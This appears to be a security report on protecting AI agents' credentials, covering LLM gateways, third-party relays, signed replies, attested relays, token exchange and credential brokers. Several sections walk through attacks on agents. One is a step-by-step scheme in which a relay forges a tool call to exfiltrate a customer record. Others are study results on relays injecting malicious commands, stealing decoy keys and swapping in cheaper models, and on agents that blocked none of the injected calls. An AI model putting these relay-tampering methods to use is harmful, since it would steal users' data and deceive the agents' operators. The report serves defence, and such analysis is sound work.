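5. **Build a new gateway on a clean machine.** Microsoft's LiteLLM attacker left several ways to return, and an administrator who tried to clean the old machine could easily miss one.
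6. **Issue new keys of every kind, and enter them only in the new gateway.** In the RAGFlow attack, any key that someone entered in the old server went straight to the attacker.

Pooling keys doesn't make a break-in easier to contain. If the gateway spreads its requests over five accounts, the intruder may get all five provider keys, and the company has to replace every one. A spare gateway would help only if its keys had never been on the main one.

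This order also has a drawback: step 1 stops every agent that depends on the gateway. Some companies will be tempted to leave the gateway running while they replace the keys. For a support agent that answers email, a few hours offline is probably better than letting an intruder choose its tool calls. A hospital or a payment company might need a spare gateway, tested in advance.

The malicious code in the poisoned LiteLLM releases searched the whole machine. After an incident like this, the owner has to revoke and replace every credential the code could read, including those unrelated to AI.

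### One gateway or many scattered keys?

A company could avoid having a single valuable target by giving each application its own provider key. A break-in at one application would then expose only that application's key. But keys could leak from many more places, and often nobody keeps track of them all.

Leaked cloud keys can keep working for years. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found more than 9,300 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud that were public and still active. Some had been public since 2022. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the keys the researchers tested still worked and that 768 gave full control of an account. With a gateway, a company has one list of provider keys and one place to replace them if they leak.

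The choice depends largely on how likely someone is to break into the gateway. Suppose a company has 20 applications, each with a 5% chance of leaking its key in a year, and that a leaked provider key costs $50,000 on average. With scattered keys the expected loss is

20 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $50,000 a year.

Now suppose the company installs a gateway and gives each application a virtual key. The applications leak just as often, but a spending limit keeps the cost of each leak to $500. A break-in at the gateway costs as much as losing all 20 provider keys, or $1 million, and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is

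20 × 0.05 × $500 + 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,500 a year.

The gateway is the better choice here, but its advantage disappears if the chance of a break-in rises to about 5%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a gateway with a default password and a public address, since Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours.

The numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out some points in favour of scattered keys. A company can often set a spending limit on each provider key and get much of the benefit of virtual keys without a gateway. All the company's prompts and replies pass through a gateway, so a break-in there can expose far more private information than one leaked key. Losing $1 million in a single week may also be harder to survive than losing the same amount over many years.

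A company with people to maintain a gateway is probably safer with one, especially if it has many applications. A team with two or three applications and nobody to install updates may do better with separate keys, each with a limit set by the provider. Either way, there is a good case for keeping tool tokens out of the gateway that handles model traffic. The support agent's database lookups don't need to pass through that gateway, and if they don't, someone who breaks into it won't find the database password there.

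## Can a relay deceive the agent that uses it?

A relay can deceive the agent that uses it. An intruder who takes over a gateway can forge tool calls, but a relay's operator can do so without breaking in. The operator is a stranger who can already read and change everything that passes through the relay, and researchers have caught some relays both reading and changing traffic.

### Why encryption doesn't help

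Agents connect to relays and model providers using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS stops outsiders from reading or changing what two computers send each other. But when a developer sets an agent to send its requests through a relay, the relay is one of those two computers. It decrypts each request, decides where to send it, and encrypts it again for the provider. The reply comes back the same way, so TLS doesn't stop the relay from reading or changing the request or the reply.

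A request can also pass through several relays. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, to reach the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the rest of the chain. Any relay can change a reply without the others being able to tell.

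### How a relay could steal a customer's record

Suppose the software company sends its support agent's model requests through a relay to save money, and a customer writes in about a failed export.

1. The model returns a tool call to look up that customer's record.
2. The relay replaces her email address in the call with another customer's.
3. The agent's software receives a valid call to a tool it offers, so it runs the lookup. The database checks the agent's password, which is genuine, and returns the other customer's record.
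4. The software sends the record to the model as the result of the call. This request also goes through the relay, which keeps a copy.
5. Instead of forwarding that request, the relay sends the agent the model's original call. The agent looks up the right customer, and the relay removes the extra lookup from the conversation before passing it on.

The customer gets a correct answer, and the extra lookup never reaches the model. Even a model immune to prompt injection would not prevent this theft. Removing the agent's mail tool wouldn't either, because the agent sends the record out in an ordinary model request.

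A relay operator can copy data without changing any requests or responses, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of a model request that passes through the relay. This can include customer records, private code and any passwords in them.

### What 428 relays did

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment and gave it tasks that involve running commands and installing packages. The agent carried out every tool call the relay returned, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and unusual processes. They counted an injection only if a relay had swapped in a command or package that an attacker controlled.

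The researchers also sent decoy credentials through the relays, including keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the private key to a wallet holding less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They counted a relay if a decoy sent through it was later used.

| What happened | 28 paid relays | 400 free relays |
|---|---|---|
| The relay put malicious code in tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
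| Someone used a decoy AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one relay that changed replies only after 50 earlier requests and another that targeted sessions that ran commands without asking the user. A company that tested either relay with ten ordinary requests would have found nothing wrong.

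Published totals for the study differ. The figure of 17 relays covers only the AWS credentials. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 relays abused credentials, apparently because it adds the wallet theft. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* counts 28 malicious relays (9 + 2 + 17), but this counts two relays twice, since the two that hid their injections are among the nine that injected. The true number is between 18, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 27 (9 + 17 + 1), if they don't overlap at all.

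The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and left out relays that serve large companies. Finding one bad relay among 28 paid ones is too little evidence to show whether paying makes a user safer. The decoys also don't reveal which operator in a chain of relays took a credential, so some of the 17 may have been run by honest operators who bought access from a dishonest one.

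Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays, and other people's relays began sending traffic through them. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was set to run commands without the user's approval, so a criminal in the researchers' position could have sent it commands to run.

### Do coding agents notice an altered reply?

Fu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with their own relay and 400 handwritten malicious tool calls. Some calls ran a script from the internet or stole private files, while others added a bug or a harmful package to the project. The researchers inserted each call into three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per set-up. In some runs the relay replaced the model's reply, and in others it rewrote the model's explanation to fit the malicious call.

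Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls, even in modes meant to be safer than approving everything. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read files without changing them. In the version tested, this restriction was an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a call that came from the relay. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but those review requests went through the same relay.

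The user might not notice either. Fu and colleagues found that injections reduced the agent's task success rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The relay in *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hid its changes more carefully. It weakened the security of the model's code, then used the victim's API key to have the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. On a large set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

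Fu and colleagues used only three tasks and ran each combination once. They also didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves commands, so their results don't show how often an attentive developer would catch a strange command.

### Substitute models

A relay can also charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. This makes the agent less secure as well as less capable. In Google DeepMind's prompt injection tests, persistent attackers succeeded far more often against three open-weight models than against Gemini 4 Argon. If a relay secretly replaced the support agent's model with one of those three, a stranger's email would be much more likely to mislead the agent.

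*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports on relays described as shadow APIs, which sell access to well-known models using their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of them by searching the code behind research papers. These relays appeared in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

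The researchers then tested three popular relay services, covering 24 combinations of service and model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and 37% through the relays. The researchers also used a fingerprinting test, which sends chosen questions to a model and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

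A fingerprint shows only which model probably answered. The three services also can't represent the other 14, and the models are now old. The study shows that neither the readers of the 187 papers nor their authors can be sure which model produced the results, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *What the Middleman Delivers*, published in November. They chose 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and asked each model 25 questions, five times each, through the relay and through the official service. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, this gap could be chance (p = 0.07).

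When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine relays still differed, and two others had begun to differ. A different model, hidden instructions or changed settings could each explain the results. The test can also miss a partial substitution. In a simulation where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests meant for Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

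### Forbidden tool calls and extra charges

Wu and colleagues also sent requests that forbade the model to call tools. Four relays returned 30 tool calls anyway, 24 of them from one relay. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and none appeared in the second round. A bad translation between request formats could have caused the calls. Still, an agent's software should enforce such a ban itself because it can't rely on the relay.

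The researchers found no malicious code in 3,332 replies to requests for code and installation instructions. This is compatible with the results from the 428 relays, of which nine (about 2.1%) injected code. At that rate, a random sample of 20 relays would include none that inject code about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰ ≈ 0.65). The requests also involved no credentials, long conversations or working tools, so a relay that injects code only when an agent is unsupervised would probably not have tampered with these replies.

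Billing was harder to explain. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. In one case, the official count was 36 tokens, and three relays reported about 4,400.

At six relays, the researchers could compare the reported usage with the money deducted from their account. The amounts matched to the cent, and one relay's charges included the extra tokens. At that relay's prices, the extra tokens in the 36-token example would cost less than a tenth of a cent per request, or around $870 per million requests. The relay may have added a long hidden instruction to each request, in which case its count was accurate. Customers can check that the charge matches the reported usage, but they cannot verify the token count itself.

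The relays in this study had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. The results therefore may not apply to the marketplaces that Liu and colleagues sampled.

### Can customers of an honest relay spy on each other?

Customers who share a provider key can sometimes find out what others have sent, even if the relay's operator is honest. This happens because of prompt caching. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as an agent's instructions and list of tools. The provider saves its work on that text, charges less when the text appears again, and reports how many tokens it reused. It usually keeps different customers' caches apart, but it treats everyone who shares a key as one customer.

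*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested for this leak in August with four requests from two accounts, called Alice and Bob.

1. Alice sends a long new prompt. The provider reports no reused tokens.
2. Bob sends the same prompt. If the provider reports reused tokens, Bob learns that someone else has already sent it.
3. Alice repeats her prompt, to confirm that the cache is working.
4. Bob sends an unrelated prompt. The provider should report no reuse, which rules out a cache that reports it for everything.

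All five open-source gateways that the researchers tested leaked in this way when customers shared a key, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. On OpenRouter, they found the leak in 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which carried about a third of the traffic.

Bob can use the leak only if he has the exact text, starting from its first word. Someone with a stolen copy of the support agent's instructions could confirm that a customer of the relay was using them, but not which customer. To read text he doesn't have, Bob must guess what comes next, test each guess and repeat. On one live route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted this way. Those pieces contained 16 bits of information, about as much as two typed characters. The attack also requires precise token counts, stable routing and many requests, so reading a stranger's prompts is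 much harder than confirming a guess.

The operator can fix the leak by giving each customer a separate part of the cache. Separate accounts may not be enough, because Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. A relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation would have to put some in the same workspace and add its own label for each customer to the cached text. Sun and colleagues estimate that separating only the private part of each prompt would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. A customer can check for the leak by opening two accounts and sending the four requests, but the result applies only to the route those requests took.

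### Three possible remedies

Users can check replies before acting on them, providers can sign replies, and operators can run relays inside protected hardware, but each remedy leaves some problems undetected.

| | Checks by the user | Signed replies | Relay in protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | Catches some | Detects | Prevents |
| Copied data | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Prevents |
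| Substitute model | Sometimes detects, by comparing answers | Detects if the signature covers the model's name | Prevents if the relay connects directly to the provider |
| False billing | Can reveal odd token counts | Detects only if the signature covers usage | Cannot detect |
| Cache leaks between customers | Detects with two accounts | Cannot detect | Cannot detect |
| Who must adopt it | The user | The provider and the user | The relay's operator and the user |

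#### Checks by the user

Liu and colleagues tried a filter that let an agent use only approved websites and software packages. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in their test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But when the attacker knew about the filter and put the malicious code on an approved site, every attack got through.

A similar filter in Fu and colleagues' study blocked only 31% to 44% of injections, probably because many didn't mention an outside site or package. The researchers also had AI models review each call, over a direct connection that bypassed the relay. These reviewers blocked 39% to 64% of injections, but 9% to 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewer and the type of injection.

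Neither kind of filter is likely to catch the altered customer lookup, in which everything is normal except the email address. The support agent's software could catch it by comparing that address with the sender's address on the message it is handling. A precise check like this also works against prompt injection, but someone has to write one for each tool, and many tool calls have no known right answer to compare with.

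#### Signed replies

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a provider signed each tool call, the agent's software could confirm that nobody had changed it on the way.

Luo and colleagues built a system of this kind called sign-c. The provider signs the parts of a reply that the agent will act on, such as the tool's name and arguments. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. It ignores harmless formatting changes, which relays often make, and rejects replies that should have a signature but don't. It also signs outgoing requests, since a relay could otherwise change the question and get a genuine signature on the answer. In tests with a widely used relay program, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response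 time.

Signatures would also protect a company whose own gateway had been compromised. But providers would have to adopt them, and according to Crosley, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. Some providers may hesitate because signing would make it safer to buy from resellers they are trying to shut down.

A signature doesn't hide the message, so the relay can still copy it. Sign-c can optionally encrypt the message, leaving readable only what the relay needs for routing. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), which proposes another signing system, notes that a signature doesn't prove that an answer is true or which version of a model produced it. A signature also doesn't make a tool call safe, because the provider will sign the call even if a stranger's email deceived the model into making it.

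#### Attested relays

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a relay designed so that its operator can't read the messages passing through it. The part that handles messages runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. A dishonest operator could put a different program in the enclave, so the user needs to check which one is running. This check is called attestation.

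1. The operator publishes the source code of the program. The user, or someone the user trusts, reads it and builds a copy, then calculates its measurement, a short code that changes if any part of the program does.
2. When the agent connects, a helper program on the user's machine sends the enclave a random number.
3. The enclave returns a document that contains the measurement of the program it is running, the random number and a code that identifies its encryption certificate. The hardware platform signs the document.
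4. The helper checks the signature and compares the two measurements. The random number shows that the document is new, and the certificate shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.
5. Only then does the helper send the agent's request.

The operator's ordinary software still chooses an account and counts usage, but it sees the messages only in encrypted form. The program in the enclave passes them on unchanged, and only to destinations written into its code. AEGIS blocked every type of attack that Liu and colleagues described. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, compared with about 4 for the same relay without an enclave.

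Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so somebody still has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the code to 851 lines to make reading it practical. When they planted ten flaws, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The design also assumes that the enclave hardware is secure, although researchers have broken into some enclaves.

The operator can still see the length and arrival time of each encrypted message. Researchers have reconstructed parts of streamed replies from this kind of information, and an operator is better placed to do this than an outsider. If the enclave sends requests to an ordinary relay, that relay can still read and change them.

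AEGIS works without help from model providers, but relay operators have to choose to run it. Operators who profit from reading or altering traffic won't, though their customers could then treat the lack of attestation as a warning. AEGIS also doesn't verify where a relay got its provider keys, so a relay using stolen keys could still pass every check.

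## How can an agent prove whom it acts for without holding a lasting secret?

An agent can prove its identity to each service with tokens that expire within minutes, name both the agent and the person it acts for, and don't work for anyone else. Where a service accepts only a permanent key, the company can keep that key in a separate program that uses it for the agent. These methods would make most of the credentials that leak into logs and settings files useless to a thief. They do much less against an attacker who deceives the agent, because the agent still has valid access.

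### Borrowed logins and delegation

Suppose an engineer asks the support agent to post a reply to a public issue. The agent could use her login, which is impersonation, or act under its own name with authority from her, which is delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* explains that a service can't distinguish an impersonator from the real person. If the agent uses her login, the code-hosting service can't let her delete a repository while stopping the agent, and the company can't cut off the agent without also locking her out.

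An agent can impersonate the engineer without getting all of her access. A token can identify her but allow only certain actions, expire quickly or work only once. This is much safer than giving the agent her password, but the service still can't tell that an agent is involved.

Much of the support agent's work needs neither arrangement. When it answers a customer's email, it acts for the company under its own identity. The customer can't delegate access to the database because she doesn't have it herself.

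### A token exchange, step by step

Token exchange is an internet standard for trading one token for another. If the code-hosting service accepts tokens from the company's authorisation server, the engineer's request could work like this:

1. The engineer logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies her. A field called `may_act` names the support agent as a program that may act for her.
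2. The software sends the authorisation server her token and the agent's own token. It asks for permission to comment on issues at the code-hosting service.
3. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that the agent may act for the engineer. It also decides whether to grant that permission at that service.
4. The server issues a new token that expires in 15 minutes.
5. The agent's software posts the comment using the new token. The code-hosting service checks the token and can record both names.

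The new token contains these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's authorisation server | Identifies who issued the token |
| `sub` | The engineer | Identifies the person the agent acts for |
| `act` | The support agent | Identifies who is acting |
| `aud` | The code-hosting service | Stops other services from accepting the token |
| `scope` | `issues:comment` | Limits what the agent may do |
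| `exp` | 15 minutes from now | Sets when the token stops working |

The company chooses the lifetime. The examples in the standard last between one minute and one hour.

The standard leaves several other safety decisions to whoever runs the server. The agent's own token is optional, and without it the server can issue only an impersonation token. The server may also skip checking which program is making the request. If it does, someone who stole the engineer's token could trade it for tokens to other services.

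A broad request can also produce more access than the agent needs. If the agent asks for one token with two permissions at two services, each permission applies at both. An agent that needs to read customer records and write comments might ask for "read" and "write" at the database and the code-hosting service. It would get four permissions, including the right to change customer records. Requesting a separate token for each service would avoid this.

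The new token has no lasting connection to the engineer's original one. If the company cancels her token, the agent's may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to cancel both. This is a good reason to give the agent's token a short lifetime.

The engineer may also have gone home by the time the agent needs her permission. *AI Identity* describes a method called CIBA, in which the agent asks the company's login system for access, which then sends a request to her phone. If she approves, the system issues the agent a token. The paper argues that this can't keep up with agents that make many requests. Somebody who receives dozens of prompts a day may well stop reading them.

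### How an agent proves which program it is

The support agent needed its own token in step 2. If it had to use a permanent password to get one, the company would only have moved the problem. Workload identity avoids this by having the computer system that runs a program confirm which program it is. The most established version is SPIFFE, a set of standards, and its main software is SPIRE. *AI Identity* explains how SPIRE checks a program:

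1. An administrator registers the support agent's identity and the properties its program should have, such as the account it runs under and a code that identifies its container image.
2. When the agent starts, it asks a small SPIRE program on the same machine for its identity.
3. The SPIRE program inspects the agent's process and compares it with the registered properties.
4. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate or token, which the system replaces automatically before it expires.

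The agent can then use this certificate to get tokens for other services or to log in to a secret store, such as HashiCorp's Vault, without a password. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE and OAuth together for its agents.

The July 2026 version of the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies this approach to agents in general. It requires each agent to have one unique identifier and credentials that expire, and it bars the language model from seeing any credential. It also lets a company's system check the agent's software and the environment it runs in each time a credential is due for renewal, and refuse to renew if, for example, someone has replaced the agent's program.

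But SPIRE doesn't check how the model uses the program it identifies. In the README attack that Goel described, the attacker's commands run in the agent's container, under the same account, so they might pass the same checks and get the agent's identity. A company can reduce this risk by running the agent's commands in a separate container with no identity of its own.

### Tokens tied to a cryptographic key

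A thief can use a stolen bearer token because the service requires nothing else. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a standard that also requires the caller to have a particular cryptographic key.

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which can make signatures, and gives out the public key, which anyone can use to check them.
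2. When the software asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key. The authorisation server ties the new token to the matching public key.
3. Each time the agent uses the token, its software signs a new proof. The proof contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a code calculated from the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request.

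If the support agent's token ended up in a log, a stranger who found it couldn't use it without the private key. A copy of the proof wouldn't help much either, since it works only briefly and for one type of request to one address. The company can further protect the private key by keeping it in hardware that signs with it but never reveals it.

An attacker who can run code inside the agent doesn't need to copy the key, because they can have the agent's software sign requests. They might also create proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later with a stolen token. A service can prevent the use of proofs made in advance by requiring each proof to include a recent number that the service chose and the attacker couldn't have known beforehand.

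DPoP also doesn't protect the content of a request. Its proof covers the web address, and the standard relies on TLS to protect the rest. A compromised gateway in front of the support agent's mail tool could therefore change the recipient of an email without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues mention another method, HTTP Message Signatures, that can also cover the content.

### How much does a shorter lifetime help?

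An API key that a company replaces every 90 days lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If a thief copies either one at a random moment in its lifetime, the key will work for another 45 days on average and the token for another 7.5 minutes.

Short-lived tokens help most when a credential leaks slowly. If a developer publishes a settings file the day after a token is saved in it, the token will have expired before anyone can find it. Expiry protects much less against fast, automated theft. The thieves who took hrbrmstr's decoys needed only seconds, and the AI agent that attacked Amazon's decoy server could have finished before a 15-minute token expired.

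An attacker who is still inside the agent can obtain fresh tokens, since the agent's software renews them automatically. A short lifetime then mainly makes it easier to remove the attacker. The attacker who stole an API key from METR used it for three weeks. With 15-minute tokens, the attacker would have had to keep returning to METR's machine for new ones. Once METR noticed the theft, it could have ended the access within 15 minutes by shutting the machine down.

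A company can easily lose this benefit by storing the short-lived token next to the long-lived refresh token that the agent uses to replace it, because a thief could take both. Jones and colleagues note that servers typically don't issue a refresh token when they exchange one temporary credential for another.

Short lifetimes also make agents depend on the authorisation server. An agent that runs for 24 hours needs 96 tokens if each lasts 15 minutes. If the server fails for more than 15 minutes, every agent that relies on it stops. With a 90-day key, the agents would probably keep running.

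### Which standards are ready?

The basic tools are finished standards, but most of the work on agents is still in draft.

| Work | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange and DPoP | Published IETF standards | Tokens that name both parties, and tokens tied to a key |
| MCP authorisation | Part of the July 2026 release, but optional | Rules for getting and checking tokens for tool servers |
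| MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable, optional extension | Lets a company decide which tool servers its employees can use |
| Agent authentication, by Kasselman and colleagues | IETF working group draft | Explains how to combine existing standards for agents |
| OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN profiles | Working group drafts | Rules for requesting approvals and for authorising MCP tools |
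| NIST's agent-identity project | Concept paper, February 2026 | Asks which standards and practices to develop further |

#### MCP

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced six changes to authorisation in the July release. One protects against a dishonest authorisation server tricking an agent's software into sending it a login code from an honest server. This is a particular risk for an agent that connects to many tool servers. The software now has to check the issuer's name in the authorisation server's reply if the reply includes one. Many servers may still leave it out, and the software can usually accept such a reply, but a later version should require the name.

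The release also requires clients to register again when a tool server moves to a different authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says this keeps a client's credentials tied to the server that issued them.

MCP's main specification still uses bearer tokens. Each token works at only one tool server, which is not allowed to pass it on to another service. If the support agent's mail server needs to call a separate calendar service, it needs a new token, perhaps through a token exchange. Fett and colleagues consider tying tokens to a key more robust than restricting where they work. They say many organisations have found such restrictions too cumbersome. Model Context Protocol lists DPoP and workload identity among the extensions assigned to a working group that it marks as completed. Because extensions are optional, the listing doesn't show how many agents use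 them.

When an agent needs another permission, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that the client request a new token with all the old permissions as well as the new one. This saves the user from approving the same things again, but an agent that handles twenty different tasks in a session could end up with every permission that any of them needed.

#### IETF, OpenID and NIST

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* reports that the IETF has received more than 20 proposals on agent identity and authorisation. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is further along than most, and a draft under the working group's own name has since replaced it. It isn't a standard yet, and *AI Identity* found that an early version had "TODO" in place of its section on security risks.

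The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, approved two drafts in June. One covers requests that a service can't authorise yet, for example because somebody still has to approve them, and the other covers authorising individual MCP tools (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

NIST's project is at an earlier stage. *AI Identity* lists five subjects in the concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues: authentication, authorisation, reliable records of who did what, controls on prompt injection, and governance. Hartman says NIST is considering SPIFFE, OAuth and its own "zero trust" approach, in which a system checks every request instead of trusting everything on the company network. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* had found no guidance from the project on how to build such a system.

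### Agents that cross organisations

The support agent might need a design file that a supplier stores on its own MCP server. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization handles this when the two companies have agreed to trust the same login system.

1. An employee logs in to her own company's identity provider, the system that manages its staff accounts.
2. The AI application gets a signed statement of who she is from the identity provider.
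3. The application sends the statement to the supplier's authorisation server.
4. The supplier's server checks the statement and issues an access token for its MCP server.

According to Model Context Protocol, Okta is the first identity provider to support this extension. Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and seven services, including Atlassian and Figma, also support it. The OpenID Foundation (2026) included it in an event testing whether different companies' products work together.

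A company's administrators can now see and control these connections in one place, and an employee can't connect a personal account by mistake. But the employee no longer approves each connection. When she logs in, her AI application can connect to every permitted server, with access based on her job rather than the task she gave the agent. This is convenient, but it adds to the ambient authority that an attacker could use.

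The method doesn't help with a service that has no existing relationship with the company. *AI Identity* points out that such a service has no reason to trust the company's identity provider and may not be able to interpret the permissions in its tokens. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents contact each other, has each agent publish an "Agent Card" that describes its skills and how to log in. A signature on the card can show who published it and that nobody has changed it, but not that the description is true.

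### Agents that call other agents

Delegation becomes harder to check when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the engineer asks the support agent to label a public issue, and the support agent passes the job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's token could name the engineer as the person it acts for, the sub-agent as the current actor and the support agent as an earlier actor.

This gives investigators a useful record, but Jones and colleagues forbid services from using earlier actors to decide whether to allow a request. The code-hosting service can base a rule on the engineer or the sub-agent, but it can't refuse a request because it came through an agent that reads email from strangers. The company's authorisation server would have to enforce that restriction before issuing the token.

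The names also show only who took part, not what the engineer asked for or whether the support agent passed on her request accurately. If a stranger's email led the support agent to give the sub-agent a different task, the sub-agent's token would look the same.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to name the acting agent across different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines identities from different organisations, evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. Both proposals are individual drafts, and services would have to adopt the same one before an agent could rely on it everywhere.

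### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

New identity systems can also widen access by accident. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw that the security company found in Microsoft's Entra ID, a service that many organisations use to manage accounts. Microsoft had added a role called Agent ID Administrator so that somebody could manage AI agents' identities without controlling everything else. In practice, a person with this role could take over other applications:

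1. They made themselves the owner of an application's identity, even if the application had nothing to do with AI agents.
2. As the owner, they added a new password or other credential to it.
3. They logged in as the application and got all of its permissions.

In a demonstration, Silverfort took over an application with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. Silverfort thinks the flaw arose because Microsoft had built agent identities on the same type of record as other applications. A permission meant for agent identities seems to have worked on other applications too.

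Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft finished releasing a fix by 9 April. The new role wasn't yet common among Silverfort's customers, so probably few of them were at risk. But about 99% had at least one application with powerful permissions. Slightly more than half were already using agent identities, and almost half of that group had more than 100 of them. The flaw would have become much more dangerous as companies appointed people to manage these agents.

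Short-lived tokens wouldn't have prevented the takeover. The attacker could create a new credential and log in whenever they liked, and the system would have treated each login as genuine. Companies therefore need to monitor who can create identities and add credentials to them, as well as how long each token lasts.

### How a credential broker works

Many services still accept only a permanent key or password, and a company may not be able to change that. A credential broker holds such secrets so that the agent doesn't have to. Hartman has proposed one called Credential Broker for Agents, in which one component decides whether to allow a request and another handles the credentials. If the support agent needs to look up a customer, the broker works like this:

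1. The agent proves its identity with a SPIFFE certificate. It also sends a description of the task and the access it needs.
2. The decision component checks the agent's identity, the database, the requested permission, the agent's usual behaviour and the risk. It has no access to any credentials.
3. If it approves, it signs the approval. It can approve a low-risk request automatically, but a person has to approve a riskier one. For the most dangerous, such as deleting data, that person also has to confirm their identity with a second factor.
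4. The credential component checks the signature and creates a token that can only read customer records and expires after, say, 60 seconds. The token is tied to the agent's key, as in DPoP.
5. The agent looks up the customer and lets the token expire. It has to ask again before it can send an email.

Hartman also suggests placing decoy credentials beside the real ones. If anyone uses a decoy, the broker cancels all of that agent's credentials and alerts the security team.

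This design works only if the service accepts short-lived tokens. If the mail service requires a permanent API key, the broker can send the request itself. The agent gets a dummy key, which the mail service wouldn't accept.

1. The agent's software writes an ordinary mail request, puts the dummy key in it and sends it to the broker.
2. The broker checks which agent sent the request. Otherwise, anyone who copied the dummy key could use the broker too.
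3. The broker checks that the request is going to the mail service. Without this check, an attacker could ask the broker to send the real key to a machine they control.
4. The broker replaces the dummy key with the real one and sends the request. Some services require a signature instead of a key in the message, in which case the broker signs the finished request with the real secret.
5. The broker returns the mail service's reply to the agent, after making sure that it doesn't contain the real key.

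A gateway does something similar when it replaces a virtual key with a provider key. *AI Identity* calls this idea a "token vault". The vault gives the agent a reference to a credential and either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token. The real key isn't exposed even if the agent prints its whole environment or uploads every file on the machine.

Having the broker make requests for the agent reduces privacy, because the broker can then read every email the agent sends and every reply. A broker that only issues tokens doesn't see this traffic, so a company may prefer to issue tokens where a service supports them and use dummy keys for the rest.

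### Does a broker just put all the secrets in one place again?

A broker can become as valuable a target as a gateway. Hartman cites LiteLLM as a warning against keeping many long-lived credentials together. He proposes separating the component that approves requests from the one that handles credentials, so that an intruder in the first finds no credentials and an intruder in the second can't approve requests.

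This separation helps, but perhaps less than Hartman suggests. An intruder in the credential component may not need approval, since that component already has the secrets or the authority to create tokens. An intruder in the decision component could approve requests from an agent they also controlled, and the credential component would issue the tokens. Each token would still be limited and short-lived, so this attack would be slower and easier to notice than copying a database of keys.

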